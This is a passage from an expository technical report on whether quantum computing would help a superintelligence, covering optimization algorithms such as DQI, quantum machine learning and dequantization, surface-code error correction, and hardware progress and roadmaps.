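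4. Apply a Hadamard gate to each node's qubit. The amplitude of each string becomes (1 + f/2)/√32, where f is the number of cut links minus the number of uncut ones.

The two perfect cuts have f = 4, so a measurement finds one of them with probability 9/16, compared with 1/8 for a random guess.

Starting with pairs of links as well would favour good cuts more strongly, but the third step would then fail. AB and CD together touch all four nodes, and so do BC and DA, so the computer could not tell which pair to erase. This is the same task that a decoder faces in error correction, where it has to infer which errors occurred from limited clues. The more errors a decoder can correct, the better DQI's answers become. If a problem has m constraints, each of which a random guess satisfies half the time, and the decoder can correct ℓ errors, then for large m DQI satisfies on average a fraction

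1/2 + √((ℓ/m)(1 − ℓ/m))

DQI is poorly suited to Max-Cut because every short loop in a network creates an ambiguity like the one in the square. A network without short loops is nearly a tree, which is easy to cut. Ojas Parekh proved in 2025 that a classical computer can exactly solve, in polynomial time, any large Max-Cut problem on which DQI guarantees a meaningful improvement over random guessing.

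DQI does much better on a polynomial-fitting problem called optimal polynomial intersection. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p. Each point y from 1 to p − 1 has a list of acceptable values, which contains about half of the possible remainders. The task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an acceptable value at as many of these points as possible.

The best known efficient classical method, Prange's algorithm, picks n points, chooses an acceptable value at each and fits a polynomial through them. If n is a tenth of p, this satisfies 10 percent of the constraints by design and half of the rest by chance, for a total of 55 percent. DQI satisfies about 72 percent. It can do so because it reduces the fitting problem to decoding Reed–Solomon codes, the kind that QR codes use, and fast decoders for these codes have existed for decades. Polynomials that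 satisfy every constraint probably exist in this case, but no one knows how to find them efficiently with a classical or quantum computer.

Nobody has proved that classical algorithms cannot exceed 55 percent, and another result in the same paper is a reason for caution. On a problem with 31,216 variables and no algebraic structure, DQI would satisfy at least 83.1 percent of the constraints. The decoding takes 8 seconds on an ordinary processor core, while simulated annealing needed 73 hours on five cores to match that percentage. But the researchers then wrote a classical program specifically for that problem, and it reached 88 percent in seven minutes.

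The quantum advantage on the polynomial problem has held up better. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Horinaga and Yamakawa, 2026) still names Prange's algorithm as the best known classical heuristic. The paper extends the advantage with a quantum algorithm that satisfies every constraint when the number of coefficients is more than three-quarters of the number of points, whatever the lists contain. Just above that threshold, Prange's algorithm satisfies about 88 percent. The required resources have also fallen. An early estimate for a problem with p = 521 was about 100 million Toffoli gates, while a later design needs 5.72 million for a problem that appears infeasible for classical computers. At 15 microseconds per gate, that would take less than two minutes.

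### What the Unique Games theorem rules out

In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a classical method for Max-Cut that, on average, cuts at least 87.8 percent as many links as the best cut. It assigns an arrow to each node, points the arrows of linked nodes as far apart as possible, and divides the arrows with a random plane. The plane separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/π. They proved the 87.8 percent bound by comparing this probability with each link's contribution to the best possible arrangement of arrows.

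For three decades, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee more. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would imply that doing so is NP-hard. It roughly states that for problems with many simultaneous constraints, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the company also published direct proofs that beating the best known guarantees is NP-hard for Max-Cut and for constraint satisfaction problems in general.

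A polynomial-time quantum algorithm that guaranteed 88 percent of the best cut on every network would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. Until October, researchers could hope that quantum computers would improve on Goemans and Williamson's guarantee without being able to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A superintelligence looking for a better guarantee on every network would in effect be looking for an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT.

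But the theorem concerns the hardest networks, and the ones planners face may be much easier. It also doesn't rule out quantum algorithms that take exponential time but are still faster than classical ones. A related result shows that it is NP-hard to do noticeably better than random guessing on the general problem DQI addresses, but that result doesn't apply to optimal polynomial intersection. The networks and equations in such proofs are built to be hard and lack the algebraic structure that makes decoding easy.

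### What planners and designers could expect

Quantum computers would probably add little to ordinary planning and scheduling. A common task is to choose as many jobs as possible from a list in which some pairs conflict. On random examples with n jobs, the running time of good classical solvers grows as only about 2^(0.03n). With 1,000 jobs that is about a billion steps, while running Grover's algorithm on every possible selection would take about 2⁵⁰⁰. Even a full quadratic speedup of the classical solver would reduce the number of steps by a factor of only about 33,000, and the Toffoli gates in Google's estimate are some 500,000 times slower than a processor's steps. A superintelligence would probably gain more by finding a better classical formulation. In many real schedules, uncertainty about travel times or demand also matters more than improving the solution by a fraction of a percent.

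Larger gains would require problems whose structure matches a good decoder. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* recommends starting with an error-correcting code that has a fast decoder, then finding the optimization problem it corresponds to. A superintelligence might be good at recognizing such structure in engineering problems that look unrelated to codes, but the structure may be rare, since timetabling and delivery routing rarely involve polynomials in modular arithmetic.

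Running DQI on the polynomial problem with p = 521 would be a good test of whether quantum computers can outperform known classical methods in optimization. Anyone could check the answer by counting the satisfied constraints, and cryptographers and AI systems could try to match it. The test would not show whether quantum computers are useful for planning.

LABS would be a better test of usefulness. Classical heuristics find noticeably worse sequences beyond about N = 200, and a laptop can score a new sequence immediately. A quantum computer would show a real gain if it repeatedly found better sequences than classical solvers with the same budget, and if its lead grew with N. The comparison should count the time spent choosing angles and any discarded runs, and it should allow classical programs written specifically for the problem.

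## Whether quantum hardware would speed up machine learning

Nobody has shown that a quantum computer would save time in practice on machine learning with text, images or code, once the comparison includes getting the data in and the answer out. Researchers have proved very large quantum advantages for learning about quantum systems. Training and running a neural network consist largely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a superintelligence built on such networks would benefit from any machine that did this much faster. Quantum gates look promising for this because a few of them can change the 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits at once.

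### Solving linear equations with amplitudes

Many proposals build on an algorithm for linear equations that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, introduced. The equations have the form Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the unknown list. Here is a small case:

¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1
¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0

This table leaves the list (1, 1) unchanged and halves the list (1, −1). These two lists are eigenvectors of the table, and the factors 1 and ½ are their eigenvalues.

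1. Store b in the amplitudes. Here b is (1, 0), an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors.
2. Use phase estimation, the method for finding a molecule's energy, to write each eigenvector's eigenvalue into extra qubits without measuring them.
3. Divide each part of the state by its eigenvalue. Gates can't enlarge the whole state, so the computer rotates a flag qubit instead. The part with eigenvalue ½ keeps its full amplitude under the flag value 1, and the part with eigenvalue 1 keeps half.
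4. Undo step 2 and measure the flag. It gives 1 with probability 5/8. Otherwise the computer starts again.

The remaining state is proportional to (1, 1) + 2(1, −1), which is (3, −1). The true solution is x₁ = 3/2 and x₂ = −1/2, so the amplitudes are in the right ratio.

For N equations, the quantum algorithm's running time is roughly log(N) × s²κ²/ε, where s is the number of nonzero entries per row, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error. A standard classical method takes about Ns√κ steps. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later gave a method that reaches high precision in much less time.

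Harrow and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any quantum program, including Shor's algorithm, as a system of this kind, so the exponential speedup is probably real for some equations. But those equations are artificial, and useful ones have to meet several conditions to get the same speedup.

### Loading the data and reading the answer

According to Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, the speedup requires that the computer can quickly load b and look up the entries of A, that κ stays small as N grows, and that the user needs only a summary of x.

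Equations that describe physics on a grid often don't meet the condition on κ. According to *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024), κ can grow as N² for these equations, and a quantum solver needs at least about κ steps. The classical method takes about N√κ steps, which is also N² in this case, so the speedup disappears.

The condition on the output matters because x has N entries, and reading them all takes at least N runs. Finding a summary of x, such as how closely it resembles another list, may take far fewer runs, but someone training a network usually wants the weights themselves.

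Loading is the hardest condition for machine learning to meet. Suppose a classical program reads a billion data items a hundred times, which takes 10¹¹ steps. Once the data are in its amplitudes, a quantum algorithm might need only about 30 steps, the base-2 logarithm of a billion. But if it has to load the items one by one, that adds a billion steps and cuts the speedup from more than three-billion-fold to about a hundredfold. Measuring the state also destroys it, so if the summary needs a thousand runs, the computer has to load the data a thousand times. That takes about 10¹² steps, ten times as many as the classical program needs.

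Many proposals assume a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would return stored items in superposition. Loading N items would still take N steps, but the computer could then use the memory repeatedly. Nobody has built a large QRAM. Aaronson adds that, to provide a speedup, it would have to work without a separate active processor for every stored number, because that many classical processors working together could solve the equations just as quickly.

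A quantum computer can avoid loading data that it can calculate from a short formula, as it can for radio waves scattering off a smooth object, but no such formula exists for a library of books.

### Tang's classical recommendation algorithm

Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that met all of Aaronson's conditions. It recommends products by sampling from a table of users' preferences, assuming that a few types of taste explain most of the table. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Tang (2018) tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but instead found one that nearly did, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*. Finding a classical algorithm that removes a supposed superpolynomial quantum speedup is called dequantization.

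The quantum algorithm loads its data from a tree of sums. If a user's ratings are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the bottom level of the tree holds their squares, 16, 4, 4 and 1. The level above holds 20 and 5, and the top holds 25. Tang saw that an ordinary computer could use the same tree to pick a rating at random. Starting from the top, the computer goes left with probability 20/25 and left again with probability 16/20, so it picks the 4 with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes 4/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 gives the same probabilities. For a million products, the tree has only about 20 levels.

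Tang's algorithm uses this kind of sampling to choose a small set of users and products, finds the main types of taste among them, and combines these into a recommendation. In a later research statement, Tang explains that this works because any pattern strong enough for a quantum measurement to extract will also show up in a very small sample.

A polynomial gap remains between the quantum and classical algorithms. *Robust Dequantization of the Quantum Singular Value Transformation* (2023) gives a running time of about √K for the quantum algorithm and about K⁸ for an improved classical one, where K is roughly the number of types of taste. With ten types, these come to about 3 and 100 million, before other factors. Tang expects the true exponents to be much smaller, but described the original classical algorithm as impractical.

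Similar methods removed the exponential speedup from several other quantum learning algorithms. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) lists principal component analysis (finding the main directions in which data vary), clustering, support vector machines (drawing a boundary between two classes), and solving linear equations whose table of coefficients has only a few main patterns. The speedup still stands for sparse equations (those with mostly zero coefficients) that lack this structure, for comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another (as in Forrelation), and for data that arrive as quantum states.

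### Learning from quantum experiments

Suppose a physicist can repeatedly produce an unknown state of n qubits and wants to predict the result of some measurement on it. Physicists usually measure each copy separately and analyse the records on a classical computer. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, proved that for some sets of states and measurements this method takes about 2ⁿ experiments, while a quantum computer that stores two copies and measures them together needs only a constant number, however large n is.

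The advantage exists because many quantum measurements disturb one another. For the measurements in this task, performing two in the opposite order either changes nothing or introduces a minus sign. When the computer applies each measurement to both copies jointly, any minus sign appears twice and cancels. The joint measurements therefore don't disturb one another, so one procedure gives information about all of them. It reveals the size of each average result but not its sign.

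This limit applies to any reasoner that has only the separate measurements to work from, even a superintelligence, because those measurements do not record enough information.

Huang and colleagues tested the joint method on a Google processor, using up to 20 qubits for the unknown state and 20 as memory. The task was to say which of two measurements would give the larger average result. For states of ten or more qubits, the conventional method could not reach 70 percent accuracy even with 5,000 experiments. The joint method reached it with fewer experiments than any conventional strategy would need, despite noise in the hardware. But the team prepared the "unknown" states on the chip. To study nature this way, scientists would need sensors that pass quantum states into a quantum memory intact.

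Tang also dequantized a version of principal component analysis for quantum states. This does not contradict the results above. As Cotler, Huang and McClean (2021) explain in *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks*, dequantization gives the classical computer quick access to the numbers describing the state. An experimenter who has only copies of the state would need exponentially many measurements to obtain those numbers.

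### Proved advantages on classical data

Quantum computers can also have a proved advantage on classical data constructed for the purpose. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a data set by Liu and others in which each number's label depends on which half of the range its discrete logarithm falls in. A quantum computer can calculate the logarithms efficiently and use them to separate the two groups. A classical computer can do hardly better than guess, unless there is an efficient classical way to calculate discrete logarithms. Natural data are unlikely to have such labels.

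*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proved a broader result, that a small quantum computer can classify data using exponentially less memory than a classical computer needs with the same number of samples. The proof makes no assumption about which problems are hard.

Quantum oracle sketching reads one item at a time, makes a small change to the quantum state and discards the item. Suppose the computer needs to flip the sign of certain items among a million. Each time one of these items appears, the computer turns that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After 100 million random samples, each of these items has appeared about a hundred times, so its amplitude has turned about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip. Those 100 million samples produce one approximate query. An algorithm with ten queries needs about a hundred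 times as much data, because it needs ten times as many queries and each must be ten times as accurate.

This saves memory but not reading time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory for the whole data set has a comparable running time in theory and may be faster in practice. Using classical simulations and the method's known accuracy, they estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers when analysing film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Even the upper estimate amounts to only about 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone.

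The saving would matter more for data too large to store. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* suggests particle colliders as a source of such data, since they produce petabytes an hour and keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. But at 15 microseconds per gate, a quantum computer that spent one gate on each byte would be about four million times too slow to process a petabyte an hour. Many of the method's operations could run in parallel, which might close some of the gap. Memory does not limit training on text. Ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), about the size of a large training set, take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The same post says the result does not yet imply that quantum computers would be useful for large language models.

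### Training large neural networks

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Liu, Liu and colleagues turned this process into linear equations in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023). An update rule containing w² isn't linear in the weight w, but it becomes linear if w² counts as a separate unknown. The rule for w² brings in higher powers, so the method ignores all powers above some limit. With a billion weights and powers up to three, there are about 10²⁷ unknowns, but 90 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold them.

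For n weights, the quantum running time then grows only as a power of log n, provided that the network is sparse, with few nonzero weights, and that errors shrink from step to step. Liu and colleagues checked the second condition in classical simulations of image-recognition networks. In a network with 7 million weights, where they kept only the largest 10 percent, a measure of the error shrank at first and then grew exponentially. A quantum computer would therefore have to read out the weights and reload them about every 100 steps. For a network with 103 million weights, they examined only the property that determines whether errors shrink.

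In November, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues estimated when this method would overtake classical computers (*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, 2026). The table assumes that the user reads out only 100 weights.

| What the comparison includes | Weights at break-even | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | About 10³ | About 30 years |
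| Also loading and readout | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| All of training, compared with ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ | More than 10²⁰ seconds |

The last running time is over 200 times the age of the universe, and DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, has fewer than 10¹² weights. Some of the assumptions favour the quantum computer, which is assumed to perform a gate every 10 nanoseconds while the classical machine performs only a billion operations per second. Others count against it, since a more efficient quantum solver exists. But the main obstacle would remain even with a better solver, because a classical computer still has to calculate the gradient once every 100 steps. Ordinary training calculates it at every step, so the quantum method can be at most about 100 times faster, however large the network.

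A quantum computer could instead speed up individual operations within ordinary training. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it would start at a disadvantage to classical hardware by a factor of about 10¹³. This combines a factor of 1,000 from slower gates, 100 from error correction, and 10⁸ from the parallel classical processing that the same money buys. A quadratic speedup would overcome this disadvantage only on problems that take more than 10²⁶ classical steps.

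Matrix multiplication offers a smaller speedup. With a QRAM, a quantum computer can approximately multiply two N-by-N matrices in about N² steps. For matrices with 16,000 rows, typical of a large language model, that is at most 16,000 times fewer steps than the schoolbook method takes. A superintelligence might greatly reduce the 10¹³ figure, but it would probably improve classical chips too.

*Quantum sequel of neural network training* (2025) reports that training on a D-Wave annealer scales better than classical training. But at one qubit per weight, an annealer with a few thousand qubits could hold only a tiny network.

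### Running a trained network

A trained network's weights stay fixed, so a quantum computer could load them into a QRAM once and reuse them for every question. In *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed quantum versions of image-recognition networks that run this way without measuring between layers. For certain shallow networks, they proved that the speedup over exact classical calculation is quadratic without a QRAM and quartic with the weights in one.

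If the inputs are in the QRAM too, the time for k layers grows as log N raised to a power proportional to k. This is exponentially faster for a few layers, but the gain soon disappears as layers are added, and large language models have dozens. For a million inputs, log N is about 20, and 20¹⁰ is already 10 trillion.

Some researchers would replace the classical network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable gates. Large circuits of this kind are hard to train because their training landscapes are flat, and Rattew and colleagues note that circuits that avoid this problem are often easy to simulate classically. *Quantum Encoding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 quantum models on 160 data sets, in which ordinary methods often did as well or better, though the models were small. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) argues that only large experiments can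 show whether simple quantum models explain some natural data unusually well, much as experience rather than theory showed what classical networks could do.

### What demonstration would change the assessment

The strongest evidence that quantum hardware can speed up machine learning on text, images or code would be a quantum computer that trained or ran a useful model faster than classical hardware of similar cost, at the same accuracy. The measured time would have to include loading the data, repeating runs and reading out the results, and the speedup would have to grow with the size of the model. A quantum random-access memory (QRAM) with millions of entries and no active processor for each one would be an important earlier sign, since many of the fastest proposed algorithms depend on QRAM.

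Researchers could test the memory advantage sooner, because it needs only about 60 logical qubits. A convincing test would use a natural stream of data too large to store, and would compare the quantum computer with classical programs written for that stream. For quantum data, researchers still need an experiment in which a sensor captures unknown states from outside the computer and joint measurements reveal something that separate measurements could not have found in a reasonable time.

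## Whether large fault-tolerant quantum computers will be built, and when

Most useful quantum algorithms need millions or billions of operations in a row. Quantinuum's Helios, a 98-qubit trapped-ion machine, has some of the lowest error rates available, yet a gate between two of its physical qubits fails about eight times in ten thousand, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). A program run directly on such qubits would probably go wrong after about a thousand gates. Large quantum computers therefore need error correction that works at scale.

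### How the surface code corrects errors

Measuring a qubit destroys its amplitudes, so a quantum computer can't find errors by reading its data. But it can measure whether qubits agree with one another. Suppose it stores α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ in three qubits, as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩, and the middle one flips:

α|010⟩ + β|101⟩

Two parity checks now follow, each using an extra qubit. One measures whether the first two qubits match, and the other whether the last two match. Both find a mismatch in each part of the superposition, so the middle qubit must be the one that flipped, and the results reveal nothing about α and β. Many real errors are small rotations, but a parity check turns each one into either a full flip or no flip at all.

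The three-qubit code can't detect a changed sign, as in α|000⟩ − β|111⟩. The surface code detects both kinds of error. It arranges data qubits in a d-by-d grid and places d² − 1 measuring qubits among them. Half of the measuring qubits check for flipped bits and half for flipped signs, and each interacts with at most four neighbours. The number d is called the code's distance, because only a chain of at least d errors, running from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge, can change the stored information undetected.

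A decoder on an ordinary computer works out which errors probably occurred. The checks can also be wrong, so the machine repeats them constantly, and the decoder looks for patterns over many rounds. It usually fails only when errors cover more than half of a chain across the grid, since the other half then looks like the likelier explanation. That takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors, so the logical error rate per round is roughly

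A × (p/p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_thr is the threshold and A is a constant. Larger codes therefore help only if p is below the threshold, as the threshold theorem in *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) states. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put the surface code's threshold at about 0.7 to 0.8 percent.

### Counting the physical qubits

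Take a physical error rate of 0.1 percent and a threshold of 0.75 percent. Increasing the distance by two then divides the logical error rate by 7.5. The constant A depends on the hardware, and the results in Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) imply a value of about 0.03. At distance 23 the logical error rate is

0.03 / 7.5¹² ≈ 10⁻¹² per round

If each logical operation takes 23 rounds, a program with a billion operations, including waiting steps, has about a 2 percent chance of an error. Each logical qubit needs 529 data qubits and 528 measuring qubits, or 1,057 in all. A thousand logical qubits would therefore need about a million physical ones, not counting the space for the difficult gates described below.

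The physical error rate has an enormous effect on this number. The table gives the requirements for the same logical error rate.

| Physical error rate | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 119 | 28,321 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 1,057 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 241 |

A machine just below the threshold is therefore nearly useless for long programs.

### Denser codes and costly gates

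High-rate codes make the small atomic designs for breaking cryptography possible by storing many logical qubits in relatively few data qubits. The largest code that Cain and colleagues analyse holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, with a distance of up to 24. Storing the same number of logical qubits in separate surface-code patches of distance 24 would take about 850,000 data qubits, or about 160 times as many.

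The checks in such a code link distant qubits, so a superconducting chip would need long connections that cross one another. Operating on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block is also harder, and so is decoding.

Every code has some gates that are difficult to protect. Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate, are usually easy to protect. A classical computer can efficiently simulate a program made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum program also needs others, such as Toffoli gates. The usual method is to prepare a "magic state" separately, check it, and use it up to perform the gate. In the design by Cain and colleagues, each Toffoli gate uses four to seven magic states, and the area that makes them takes about 500 qubits.

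Using a magic state involves a measurement whose result determines the next operation. The decoder has to interpret that result before the program can continue, so the computation stalls if the decoder falls behind. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) gives the time available for decoding as less than a microsecond on average for superconducting machines and about a millisecond for atoms and ions.

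### What experiments have shown

In Google Quantum AI's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), increasing the size of the code from distance 3 to distance 5 lowered the error rate only slightly, from 3.028 to 2.914 percent per round.

In August 2024, the same group reported that each time it increased the code distance by two, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7, the logical qubit used 101 physical qubits and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best of those physical qubits. In a separate test at distance 5, the decoder kept up with the machine for up to a million rounds. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) later found that errors also fell as distance increased on an IBM processor available to customers over the cloud.

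Trapped ions now have much lower logical error rates. In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues tested a relative of the surface code on Helios (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*). Each increase of two in the code distance cut the logical error rate about twelvefold. At distance 7 they saw three failures in 580,000 rounds, or about five per million, though with so few failures the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. Encoding at distance 5 made two-qubit Clifford gates about 13 times as reliable as on bare ions. The team decoded the results afterwards and did not test magic states.

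Google tested a technique called magic state cultivation in the same month, and Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that it works on the company's hardware. The technique reduced errors about fortyfold, to roughly one in ten thousand, using 54 physical qubits (Rojas, *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*, 2026). A program with 100 million Toffoli gates would need an error rate closer to one in a billion.

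Neutral-atom machines are larger. Cain and colleagues report that by March 2026 these machines had run fault-tolerant operations on up to 500 qubits, with physical error rates at about half the threshold. Researchers had also trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but had not yet computed with them.

On 2 December 2026 Quantinuum published an experiment that combined most of the parts needed for fault-tolerant quantum computing. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes how Helios stored eight logical qubits in 30 ions, prepared magic states in a different code, and transferred them to the main block. At seven points, a graphics processor decoded the checks, and the machine used the result to determine its next step. Decoding typically took about one millisecond and never more than 34 milliseconds, which was less than the 40 milliseconds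 that the simplest circuit took (EconoTimes, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance*, 2026).

The most complex test, a Toffoli gate, was much less impressive. The team discarded a quarter of the runs and did the final decoding offline. The remaining runs gave the right three-bit answer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Unprotected ions would probably have succeeded well over 95 percent of the time, since a Toffoli gate needs only six two-qubit gates. The experiment showed that the parts can work together, but not yet that they can compute more accurately than unprotected qubits.

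| Experiment | Logical qubits | Logical error rate | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | 1 | 2.9% per round | 25 rounds |
| Google, 2024 | 1 | 0.143% per round | 250 rounds |
| Quantinuum, October 2026, storage | 1 | 0.0005% per round | 20 rounds |
| Quantinuum, October 2026, Clifford gates | 2 | 0.007% per gate | 209 gates |
| Quantinuum, December 2026 | 8 | 0.72% per layer of gates | 7 real-time decisions |

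### Company roadmaps and outside forecasts

IBM plans to deliver a machine called Starling in 2029 that would run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits (EconoTimes, *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*, 2026). Quantinuum plans a machine called Sol for the second half of 2027 and a fully fault-tolerant one, Apollo, for 2029. Starling would have too few logical qubits for the published attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves or for the FeMoco calculation, which each need about 1,200.

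Companies have a mixed record of meeting such targets.

| Earlier plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| IBM, 2020: a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 | IBM released it in December 2023 |
| IBM, 2022: more than 4,000 linked qubits in 2025 | IBM's main new chip that year had 120 qubits, as the company put more emphasis on accuracy |
| Quantinuum, 2024: Helios in 2025 | Quantinuum released it in November 2025 |
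| IBM, until November 2026: nine linked processors in 2027 | IBM now plans to link two larger ones |

The last change leaves the planned total at about 1,000 qubits (Holwerda, *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, 2026). It also reduces the number of links between chips. These links transfer a qubit's state with 99.4 percent fidelity, below IBM's target of 99.9 percent (Dotson, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*, 2026).

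The US defence research agency DARPA is independently checking companies' plans to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer worth more than it costs. IBM (2026) announced in October that it had reached the programme's third stage, in which outside experts test the hardware and designs. Reaching that stage means DARPA considers the plan worth testing, not that it expects the plan to succeed.

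Experts in the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey put the average chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 in a day would be built within ten years at roughly one in five to one in three. They answered before most of the results above, and before the estimated number of qubits required fell sharply, so they would probably give higher figures now. A machine with a hundred or more good logical qubits around 2030 looks plausible. One with a thousand or more would also require manufacturing on a much larger scale, and its date is harder to predict.

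### Kalai's argument about correlated noise

Gil Kalai expects errors in highly entangled systems to affect many qubits together. If he is right, the formula for the logical error rate fails. In a distance-23 code, a logical error requires at least 12 physical errors, which are extremely unlikely to coincide if they are independent. A single event that flips 12 qubits could be far more common than such a coincidence.

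Google's 2024 data give him some support. The share of checks that detected an error rose from 7.7 percent at distance 3 to 8.7 percent at distance 7. The team attributed this rise to unwanted interactions between qubits and to the edges of small patches, and expected it to level off. Larger codes also helped somewhat less than the formula predicted, which the team suspected was due to extra correlations between errors.

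The team also ran longer versions of the three-qubit code, which can reach much lower error rates because they correct only one kind of error. The error rate stopped falling at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits on the 72-qubit chip, and the team did not know why. If the frequency of bursts grew in proportion to the number of qubits, a 500,000-qubit machine would have about two every second.

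But the bursts don't closely match Kalai's prediction, because they occurred in a code that creates little entanglement. Engineers have also reduced correlated errors before. In 2022, high-energy impacts on Google's chip kept the logical error rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶, and engineers later largely fixed the problem by changing the chip's junctions.

The October 2026 results from Helios are stronger evidence against Kalai's view. Lavasani and colleagues found that checks detected errors about equally often in codes using 13, 37 and 73 ions. Errors in one round were correlated only with errors in the same or adjacent rounds. Kalai could reply that 73 ions are still few. If the trend continued to code distance 17, 433 ions would give a logical error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but nobody has tested it that far.

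Kalai would look right if larger codes stopped reducing logical errors on several kinds of hardware, even though the individual gates were as good as before. Refuting him requires a long computation with many entangled logical qubits. Counting errors would be slow, because a logical qubit with an error rate of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per round would fail only about once in five years if each round took three milliseconds. A better test would be a program with 100 million operations and an answer anyone can check, such as the factors of a large number.

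*The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) raises the separate objection that published results leave out some of the resources used to suppress noise. In one surface-code experiment it cites, idle qubits needed up to about 484 control pulses per round, and the logical error rate was far higher without them. This is a good reason to count the power and control equipment a large machine would need, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

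### Which steps more intelligence could shorten

A superintelligence could help most with design. Cain and colleagues calculate that better codes, circuits and algorithms have cut the number of qubits needed for Shor's algorithm by a factor of about 100,000 in two decades, without any change to the hardware. They also note that the lasers in neutral-atom machines perform gates only about 0.1 percent of the time. Steering a laser's beam to other atoms during idle periods could let it operate on up to a thousand times as many atoms.

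Control and diagnosis are also largely problems of reasoning. On Helios, unusual patterns in the parity checks revealed that the machine was tracking the phases of some qubits inaccurately, and the team fixed this in software. A superintelligence might find many such faults in data that laboratories already have.

Decoding may be a smaller obstacle than it once seemed, at least for slower machines. Ivezic (2026), in *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU*, reports that twelve laptop cores kept pace with a simulated trapped-ion machine of 408 logical qubits. Superconducting machines leave much less time for decoding, but AI-trained decoders may help.

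Building and testing the hardware would still take time. IBM (2026) reported in August that its first two connected refrigeration modules took almost five days to cool to 4 kelvin, and they had to get colder still before any chip could run. A team that redesigns a chip has to manufacture it, cool it and measure it before learning whether the change worked. Rare errors are especially slow to study. If a fix reduced Google's hourly error bursts to one a day, confirming this on a single machine would take several days, however good the analysis.

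A superintelligence could choose better experiments and run many of them at once, but only with enough factories, refrigerators and lasers. IBM (2026) said in June that it would spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years, including on manufacturing. If equipment on that scale were already in place, a superintelligence might develop a large fault-tolerant quantum computer considerably sooner. If it had to build the factories first, construction could take longer than the research.

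## What AI systems are finding in quantum algorithms, circuits and decoders

In a 2003 essay, Shor suggested that people may have found few quantum algorithms because they have poor intuition for interference, or because few exist. AI systems have now done enough work on quantum computing to partly test these explanations. Most of their results reduce the resources that known algorithms need. A few are new algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than any earlier method's, and several are proofs about the limits of quantum speedups.

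### Proving that a program works before anyone can run it

Programmers usually test a program by running it on many inputs, but ordinary computers can run only small or restricted quantum programs. As *QEDIA* (2026) points out, testing would be awkward even on a large quantum computer, because inspecting the program's state partway through a run usually changes it.

In November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI avoided the problem by requiring proofs instead of tests.

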